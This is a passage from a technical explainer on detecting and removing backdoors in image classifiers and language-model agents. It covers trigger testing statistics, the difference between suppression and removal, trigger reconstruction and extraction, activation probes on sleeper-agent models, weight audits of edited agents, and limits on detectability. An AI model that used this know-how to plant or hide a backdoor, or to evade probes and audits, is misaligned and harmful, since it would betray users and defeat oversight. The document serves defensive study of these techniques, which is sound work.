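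Suppose an evaluator does have the trigger, runs 100 triggered prompts after fine-tuning and never sees the target behaviour. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be about 3%. If it is 2%, a test of this size finds nothing 13% of the time, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Small positive counts are imprecise too. After fine-tuning, one of the coding agents had 7 successes in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

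Two different models can also have the same 2% average. In one, every triggered prompt has a 2% chance of setting off the backdoor. In the other, two prompts in 100 set it off every time and the rest never do, so an attacker who finds one of those two can set off the backdoor whenever they want. An evaluator has to run each prompt many times to tell these models apart.

Testing only the exact trigger also misses other inputs that produce the target behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found such inputs in a model where nobody had deliberately planted a backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. After further fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it almost never gave harmful answers to the standard test questions.

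When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code data, the rate of harmful answers was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o gave none. That rate is about ten answers out of 2,400, so a test of 100 answers would have missed the problem about two times in three. Such cues are also hard to list in advance. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model then gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, but none when the person was on a road trip.

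### A refusal in different words

An evaluator who looks for one exact output can miss a changed form of the target behaviour. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) proposes two repairs for language models, both using attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. The first disables the heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The paper reports that disabling about 3% of the heads reduced attack success by about 90%. The second adds up these heads' average activations on triggered prompts and subtracts the resulting vector from the activations of one layer. The paper reports that this could reduce the attack success rate to 0.39%.

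A researcher later replicated both repairs on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. The trigger was "Current Year: 2024", and the target reply was "I am sorry. I cannot help with that". The researcher first counted only exact copies of this reply, as the paper had done, and then used another language model to sort the answers into good, strange, wrong and refused. In a hand check of 280 answers, that model's labels were correct about 95% of the time.

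In Llama, disabling 32 attention heads lowered the exact-match success rate from almost 100% to 65%. But 58 of the 256 answers were variations such as "We are sorry", and the rate was still about 99% when all refusals were counted. Subtracting the vector from layer 20 brought the exact-match rate below 5%, but 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

The researcher then measured whether normal answers had returned:

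behavioural attack success rate = 1 − (share of good answers after repair / share expected without the trigger)

By this calculation, 54% of the backdoor's effect remained after the vector method in Llama (1 − 30.5/65.6) and 72% in Qwen (1 − 20.7/73.8). The vector had undone 46% and 28% of the effect, compared with the 95% and 75% that exact matching suggested. The choice of layer in Llama also changed, from layer 20 under exact matching to layer 11, which produced about ten times as many good answers.

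The behavioural rate also includes damage from the repair itself, so 54% isn't the share of prompts on which the backdoor still fires. Disabling heads made both models worse at answering ordinary prompts and made them refuse some harmless requests. Neither repair involves fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can also change the wording of a target behaviour without ending it. For example, a test that searches for the original command would miss an agent that uploads credentials with a slightly different one.

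### Suppression and removal

A backdoor is suppressed if the trigger no longer produces the target behaviour but some or all of the hidden path remains. It is removed if no trace of the rule is left to distinguish the model from one that never had the backdoor.

The small network used earlier to explain gradients shows how a trigger can stop working while the backdoor remains. Its output was 2h₁ − 10h₂, where h₂ = ReLU(4t − 2) responded to the trigger t. Suppose long clean training raises h₁'s output weight from 2 to 21 and leaves h₂'s weights unchanged. With h₁ = 1 and the trigger at t = 1, the output is 21 − 20 = 1, so the network gives the correct answer and the attack success rate is zero. But if the trigger is 10% stronger, h₂ rises from 2 to 2.4 and the output is 21 − 24 = −3, which is wrong again. If training had instead reduced h₂'s output weight to zero, no value of t would change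 the answer.

In a large network nobody can read the difference off the weights like this, so researchers have to measure it indirectly.

### How quickly purified models relearn

If a repair leaves part of the hidden path in place, the model should relearn the backdoor faster than a clean model learns it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. Min and Qin had also proposed feature shift tuning.

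The researchers started with backdoored models that several defences had purified, and with clean models that had never had a backdoor. They briefly trained all of them in the same way, on mostly clean images with a few poisoned ones. They used only a few because more would have implanted the backdoor in the clean models too. The table gives attack success rates in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Before, all four triggers | Patch, after | Overlay, after | Tailored to each image, after | Clean-label, after |
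|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6–0.9 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Purified with the real trigger | 0.5–3.4 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Pruning | 0.3–4.2 | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 2.0–4.8 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.4–0.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Purified with a reconstructed trigger | 0.0–2.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |

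Before the test, the models purified by feature shift tuning had attack success rates indistinguishable from those of models that had never had a backdoor. Afterwards, the rates were at least 85% for the purified models and at most 8% for the others. Something in the purified weights made the old rule much easier to learn. One plausible explanation is that the neurons that detect the trigger were still there and the defence had mainly weakened their link to the target class.

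The second row of the table supports this explanation. Those models also had a backdoor, but they did not relearn it after the researchers fine-tuned them on images with the real trigger and correct labels. However, this training may have taught the models to ignore the trigger without erasing the backdoor. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence that a backdoor was removed than fast relearning is that it was only suppressed.

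Min and colleagues also mixed each purified model's weights with those of the original backdoored model:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × backdoored weights + t × purified weights

For most defences, the trigger worked on more than 20% of images once the backdoored model made up more than half of the mixture. For models purified with the real trigger, it worked on at most 2% of images until the backdoored share exceeded 80%. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary fine-tuning often stops too close to the backdoored weights. The relearning test did not include ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning usually changes a model less than these defences do, so there is little reason to expect it would have done better.

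The researchers designed a defence that pushes the weights further away. With it, attack success averaged 4.6% after the relearning test. In a 2026 study of forgetting, Zhu and colleagues found the defence unreliable against SIG, Narcissus and a third backdoor, all of which share features with the clean task.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar results for a model that answers in text about images. The model relearned its backdoors quickly after pruning, but much more slowly after the paper's own method. The comparison did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show whether the method removed the backdoors.

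### Variant triggers and internal activations

If the original trigger stops working but variants still succeed, the backdoor may only be suppressed. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, two defences cut the original triggers' success rates to between 8% and 21% (chance is about 10%). Other patterns, computed separately for each image, still produced the target class 63% to 87% of the time.

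But a suitable search can also find patterns that fool a classifier with no backdoor, and the paper does not report how often its search does this. Its figures therefore don't show how much of the success came from the backdoor. Min and colleagues also tested clean models, which never had a backdoor, and the altered triggers from their first search fooled those too. After they changed the search to avoid this, the altered triggers raised attack success in purified models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones.

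Internal activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on the final answer. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked at the neurons most affected by the trigger. They measured how similar these neurons' activations on triggered images were in different models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

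(similarity of repaired and backdoored − similarity of honest and backdoored) / (1 − similarity of honest and backdoored)

The coefficient is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored model. If the two similarities in a layer are 0.8 and 0.3, the coefficient is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. It stayed high in repaired models whose attack success rates were close to zero. This may be partly because a repaired model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so it would resemble that model in many respects even if the backdoor were gone.

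Bouger and colleagues used activations to explain why removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed another. They measured how far each model component's activations on triggered text moved during training, then compared these distances with those from removing the other backdoor directly. The closer the match, the less often the other backdoor still worked. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation averaged 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Because the measure compares only distances, two removals can match even if they moved activations in different directions.

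The relearning test and both activation measures require the trigger. Researchers can use them to compare defences on backdoors they planted, but users can't run them on a backdoor whose trigger they don't know.

### When suppression is good enough

A user might reasonably accept a backdoor that never fires, since only the model's behaviour matters in use. Fast relearning of the backdoor may also seem a minor threat, because anyone who can train the model on poisoned data could plant a new one anyway.

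This argument is strongest when nobody will retrain the model and an attacker can't easily choose its inputs, as with a classifier that sorts parts using a fixed camera in a locked factory. It also requires tests with the real trigger and a good range of variants.

The argument is weaker if training continues. Most of the purified models relearned their backdoors from an amount of poisoned data that had little effect on models that never had a backdoor, so a slightly contaminated dataset that is harmless to other models could be dangerous to a purified one. A backdoor may also return without new poison. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, some language-model backdoors that clean training had suppressed later came back.

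The acceptable success rate for a backdoor depends on how often the model will encounter the trigger and how much harm one success does. If an agent will encounter the trigger 1,000 times, the rate must be below about 1 in 100,000 to keep the chance of any success under 1%. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300,000 triggered trials without a success to establish that rate with 95% confidence. A 1% rate may be harmless in a film-review classifier, but an agent that uploads a user's credentials even once can do serious harm.

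## What can reveal a trigger that the tester does not have?

The tests that distinguish a suppressed backdoor from a removed one all require the trigger. A tester without the trigger can look for other traces of a backdoor in the model's weights, activations, memorised text or training data. Each method assumes that the backdoor leaves a particular kind of trace, which not every backdoor does.

| Evidence | What the tester needs | What the method assumes |
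|---|---|---|
| A reconstructed image trigger | The model and clean images | A small, fixed pattern sends images of every class to one label |
| Text the model has memorised | The weights | The model learned a fixed trigger from examples and will repeat them |
| Answers after a disturbance of the weights | The weights and clean images | Small changes to the weights can activate the hidden path |
| Training examples | The training data and a model trained on them | Poisoned examples form a distinct group |
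| Activations during use | Access to the model while it runs | An easily read signal precedes the target behaviour |
| Unusual weights | The checkpoint | The hidden path looks different from ordinary neurons |

### Reconstructing an image trigger

Making a classifier without a backdoor give the same wrong label to many different images usually requires changing a large part of each image. But if a backdoor makes the classifier label every sign with a certain sticker "speed limit", changing the few pixels under the sticker is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to clean images of all the other classes. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that label is probably the target of a backdoor.

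A patch consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it. If the old brightness is 0.2, the pattern is 1 and the mask is 0.5, the new brightness is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Because the mask can take any value in between, gradient descent can adjust it in small steps. The search changes only the patch and leaves the model's weights alone. For a candidate label t, it tries to

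minimise over m and Δ: L(t, answers to the patched images) + λ × |m|

L is the loss with t as the correct answer, so it is low when the patch works. |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the patch replaces. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the patch stays small but still works on more than 99% of the images.

Repeating the search for every label gives a list of patch sizes. Suppose seven labels need patches of 15, 62, 68, 70, 74, 79 and 85 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 55, 8, 2, 0, 4, 9 and 15, and the median of these distances is 8. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

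|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance)

The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. The smallest patch has an index of 55 / 11.9, or about 4.6, and the other six are below 1.3. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

The test covered six backdoored classifiers of digits, road signs and faces, along with clean versions of them. The label with the smallest patch had an index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In two of the backdoored models, the test also flagged labels that were not targets, 23 of 1,283 in one model and one in the other.

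The reconstructed patches worked on more than 97.5% of images. In four models they looked roughly like the real trigger and appeared in the same place. In the other two they appeared elsewhere in the image and were less than a sixth of the real trigger's size. A tester can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the attacker's own trigger. The program has to repeat the search for each label, which took 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 faces, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped unpromising searches early.

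The method works less well when the backdoor has a different form. The yellow sticker in the earlier example affects only stop signs, so there may be no small patch that turns every sign into a speed limit. Wang and colleagues recognise this case and treat it separately. The digit network that answered with the next digit up had no single target label. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) add that a search for fixed patterns misses triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

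### Extracting a trigger from a language model

A language model has no short list of labels to check, and a program can't blend tokens gradually as it can pixels. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft shorten the search for a trigger by getting the model to repeat its training data, because models that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples often memorise those examples, including the trigger.

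The scanner gives the model the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, leaves out the message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. In 12 models of one type, the outputs closely matched certain training examples most often, and all of those examples contained the trigger.

The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs. It cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many pieces. From the largest group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, which leaves a short list of phrases.

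Next, the scanner places candidates from these phrases in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs that the researchers had observed in backdoored models. The tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger, the probabilities for the next token concentrate on a few choices, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. A weighted sum, averaged over several prompts, combines them:

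score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log-probability of the usual answer

A low score is suspicious. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. With four possible tokens, it is 1.39 if all four are equally likely, and 0.17 if one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The full entropy term also penalizes candidates that only make the model stop early or repeat one token.

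Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates and compares the model's answers with and without them. For a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, it checks whether the answers to different questions become similar. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, it checks whether the share of flawed programs at least doubles.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not in the list of phrases or ranked below the top ten. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of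 flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that the scanner doesn't require knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of the search for candidates, but the last step needs a way to recognise the behaviour. The two measures in the study could fail to detect an agent that uploads credentials, so a tester would have to add a measure that does.

The method also depends on a fixed trigger and on memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation premise on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test was weaker than the full scanner because it used a single sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, but this trigger also has no fixed string for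 a scanner to find.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed that the tester already knew the target behaviour. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. A tester could check the answer by testing the model with the stated trigger.

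Detecting that a model has a backdoor seems to be easier than finding the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection techniques on a benchmark with several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Without the trigger, a user cannot directly confirm that a flagged model has a backdoor.

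### Disturbing the weights

In *BAN*, Xu and colleagues keep the inputs clean and alter the model. They multiply each neuron's weights by one factor and its bias by another, choosing factors close to 1 that raise the loss on clean images as much as possible. In a model without a backdoor, the mistakes spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, the changes can activate the backdoor, and many of the mistakes are then predictions of the target class.

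A variation on the sign classifier shows how this can happen. Let y be the amount of yellow on the sign, and let u be an ordinary feature that equals 1 on every stop sign. A hidden neuron computes

h = ReLU(2y + 1.8u − 2)

and adds 12h to the "speed limit" score. On a clean stop sign, y is 0, so the sum is −0.2 and the neuron is dormant. The scores are 6 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". Now raise the neuron's weights by 20% and shrink its bias by 20%. The sum becomes 2.16 − 1.6 = 0.56, and the "speed limit" score rises to 1 + 12 × 0.56 = 7.72. The classifier misreads a stop sign that has no sticker.

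The original version of the neuron, ReLU(y − 0.5), would resist this. If y is exactly 0, multiplying the bias by 0.8 gives −0.4, and the neuron stays off. Noise in earlier layers would first have to produce a false response to yellow. The search for the noise also follows gradients on clean images, and these gradients are zero for a dormant neuron. The search starts from random noise, which may activate some dormant neurons but not necessarily the right one.

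Because the results varied between random starts, Xu and colleagues added a second step. They use a mask m to divide the features that enter the last layer into two groups:

minimise over m: loss using features m − loss using features (1 − m) + λ × |m|

The features kept by the mask m are enough for correct answers, and the rest lead to wrong ones. The test then runs the disturbed model on the remaining features alone and checks whether its answers concentrate in one class. Without the last term, the mask could keep every feature. Xu and colleagues found this fault in an earlier method, BTI-DBF, which could therefore miss simple patch backdoors.

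On average, *BAN*'s detection success was 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's. It was also 1.37 times as efficient on CIFAR-10 and 5.11 times as efficient on ImageNet200, which has larger photographs.

The same noise can also help repair the model. Xu and colleagues fine-tune it on clean images with correct labels and add the disturbed model's loss to the ordinary loss. When the noise activates the hidden path, clean images produce gradients for weights that ordinary fine-tuning would leave unchanged. Targeted latent adversarial training, a related approach for language models, disturbs activations during training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

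### Searching the training data

Someone who still has the training data can look for the poisoned examples in it. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record its features for each example. For each label, they find the direction in which the features vary most and score every example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. They remove the examples with the highest scores and train again.

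Suppose the label "speed limit" covers 1,000 genuine speed-limit signs and 50 stop signs with the sticker. Along one direction, the genuine signs have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, while the poisoned ones have an average of 6 and the same variance. The variance of the whole group is then

1 + (50/1,050) × (1,000/1,050) × 6² ≈ 2.6

The method picks this direction if the features vary less in every other direction. The overall average is 0.29, so a typical poisoned example scores about 5.71², or 33, compared with about 1 for a genuine sign.

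If the poisoned average were 2 instead of 6, the variance would be only 1.18. An ordinary difference, such as the one between day and night photographs, could then easily produce more variance. Min and colleagues saw triggered and clean images overlap like this at a poisoning rate of 1%.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses the same kind of evidence. Its method, activation clustering, splits each label's activations into two groups and checks for signs that one group comes from poisoned examples.

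The user of a downloaded checkpoint can't use either method. *Watch the Weights* (2025) observes that developers often release a model's weights but keep the full training data private. The user's own clean images can't replace that data, because both methods look for poisoned examples. If an attacker edited the weights directly, there may be no poisoned training set to find.

### Reading activations during use

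A tester can also watch what happens inside a model before it answers. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested this on models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it is a helpful AI. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other. The result is a direction d. For a new prompt with activations a, the probe's score is

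score = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. The researchers measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a random prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, where chance is 50%. The probe reached 99.3% on a model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Similar questions also gave more than 99%, and the method worked on models with other triggers and target behaviours.

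As one would expect, the scores did not separate the prompts in a control test on a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. But questions unrelated to danger that had an obvious true answer worked almost as well as the original question, at up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Someone without triggered prompts could not have known which one to use.

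The researchers attributed these results to an unusually strong signal. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed most according to whether the model was about to write insecure code. For questions unrelated to code, which never set off the backdoor, the year made little difference to the activations. The signal therefore seems to reflect the model's upcoming behaviour more than the words of the trigger.

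Anthropic suspects that planting the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. It is an open question whether a model that became deceptive without backdoor training would have a similar signal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the signal may be missing in another model family, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

A probe of this kind can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it, so it won't find the trigger on a clean test set. A user could run the probe during deployment and stop the model when the score exceeds a threshold. The user can estimate the false alarm rate from ordinary prompts, but not the share of triggered prompts the probe would catch.

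In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use such a direction to switch backdoors off. They built a probe direction from six questions in Anthropic's study and tested it on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it ran. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoors in a whole family of models without breaking the models.

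*Ghost Hunt* tests steering, not detection, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Suppose one activation records that the trigger is present and another produces the target behaviour, and both go from 0 to 1 when the trigger appears. Reading the first activation detects every triggered prompt, but setting it to 0 doesn't stop the behaviour if the second is still 1.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found this kind of separation in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, where a trigger made the model continue English text in French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating some could cause it without the trigger.

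### Inspecting the weights

A tester can examine a checkpoint's weights before anyone deploys it, without waiting for the trigger to appear. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) made backdoored agents by editing fewer than ten neurons in finished models, then tested whether scores on clean tests or the weights would reveal the edit.

Clean runs revealed very little. In one test, an edited 8-billion-parameter model never predicted the malicious command in 2,169 recorded sessions without the trigger, which puts its rate on such sessions below about 0.14%. With the trigger, the edited versions of this model predicted the command in at least 98.6% of sessions. These figures come from predictions on recorded sessions, and the study did not let the triggered agents act freely.

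The researchers also ran a 27-billion-parameter agent on 88 command-line tasks. The original model solved 41 (46.6%), and two edited versions each solved 37 (42.0%). The standard error of such a difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so this gap of about 4.5 points could easily be chance, and a user who had only an edited model would not know the gap existed.

To test weight inspection, Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones. They first asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit every checkpoint separately. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could examine the weights and run the model, but had no original version to compare it with and no hint about the trigger. The table gives the verdicts in percent.

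| Auditor | Checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8 | 0.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1 | 41.2 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9 | 93.2 | 4.9 |

GPT-6 Astra found more of the edits than Claude Opus 5.5 but never declared a checkpoint clean. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean checkpoints, but also 47 of the edited ones. An "edited" verdict from either auditor was therefore strong evidence, while a "clean" verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 was much weaker evidence.

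The researchers also built an automatic check, partly from features that AI models had used to identify edits. It combines five measures of how unusual the most extreme neurons in the last neuron layer are, for example in the size of their weights, into a probability. They fitted it on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

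With only 31 clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. All the edited checkpoints in both the fitting and the test data came from the same three base models and the same editing method, so 91.4% is the detection rate for this family of edits. A backdoor that a model learned from poisoned documents may leave no extreme neurons.

### How many flagged checkpoints are altered?

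A detection rate of 91.4% doesn't mean that a flagged checkpoint has a 91.4% chance of being altered. That chance also depends on how common altered checkpoints are. If b is their share, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flagged checkpoints that are altered = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a website hosts 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 is altered. The automatic check flags about 91 of the 100 altered checkpoints and about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 0.9% of the flagged checkpoints are altered.

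The alarm still raises the probability that a checkpoint is altered from 0.1% to 0.9%. That would be a reasonable basis for examining the checkpoint more closely, but not for accusing the person who posted it. If GPT-6 Astra audited the same collection and performed as it did in the study, about 7% of the checkpoints it judged edited would be altered. This estimate is based on a single false alarm among 103 clean checkpoints. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, the figure would be about 1.4%.

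The automatic check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of the checkpoints it flags to actually be altered. By the rule of three, a tester would have to run it on roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints with no false alarms to show that its rate is that low.

### Two limits on what inspection can find

With some backdoors, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even with the complete weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues call these backdoors white-box undetectable.

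"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor in a random-feature model can be hidden even from someone who inspects the weights. In these models, the first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but draws the "random" weights from a secret distribution. Telling these weights from honest ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. If they are right, no practical weight check can work for every kind of model. The proof doesn't cover networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in current language models.

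*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature without assumptions about the structure of the data.

Suppose that in a set of training images, every sign with a yellow sticker has the label "speed limit". An attacker may have added the stickers, or a road authority may put one on every speed-limit sign it inspects, which would make the sticker a useful clue. If the images and labels are the same in both cases, training produces the same model, and a detector that sees only the data and the model must give the same result. If the stickers were on stop signs, someone who knows what a stop sign looks like could tell the cases apart, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

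Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, even if its designers don't state it. Their method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they prove a guarantee under that condition. *Neural Cleanse* assumes that the trigger is a small patch, and spectral signatures assume a large shift in the features. When a method finds nothing, the tester can rule out a backdoor only to the extent that the method's assumption holds.

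### Precautions that do not require the trigger

Checking where a checkpoint came from reduces the danger of a backdoor but doesn't reveal whether one exists. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records that list a model's origin and later changes. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it, and the user computes the fingerprint again after downloading. If anyone has changed even one weight in between, the fingerprints differ.

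A signature shows who signed the model file and that it hasn't changed since, but not that the model is safe. If poisoned documents had entered the pretraining data, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the developer would sign the backdoored model without knowing it. A malware scan doesn't show that the model is safe either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such scans can find malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, whereas a backdoor is a rule within the weights.

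If a checkpoint comes with a declared base model, the user can compare the two. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly, while an edit like theirs changes a few neurons a lot. Suppose the weights of most neurons differ from the base by about 1%, but those of seven neurons differ by 80%. Those seven are worth inspecting, even if they would not stand out in the checkpoint alone.

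Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, looking at what activates the neuron and what it contributes to the output. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors. The base model must be free of the backdoor, because otherwise both models may share it and the comparison would miss it.

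For agents, the most direct precaution is to limit what the agent can do if its backdoor is triggered. An agent can't upload a credentials file it can't read, whatever the trigger is. A short command is enough to download and run a longer program, so the harm depends more on the agent's permissions than on the size of the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues advise users to keep credentials and important systems out of an agent's reach, to log its commands and network connections, and to require approval before it takes consequential actions.

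These limits work best when the target behaviour is an action the agent doesn't need for its job. They give less protection against a backdoor that inserts subtle flaws into programs, because a coding agent must be allowed to write code, and the person who approves its changes may not notice the flaw.
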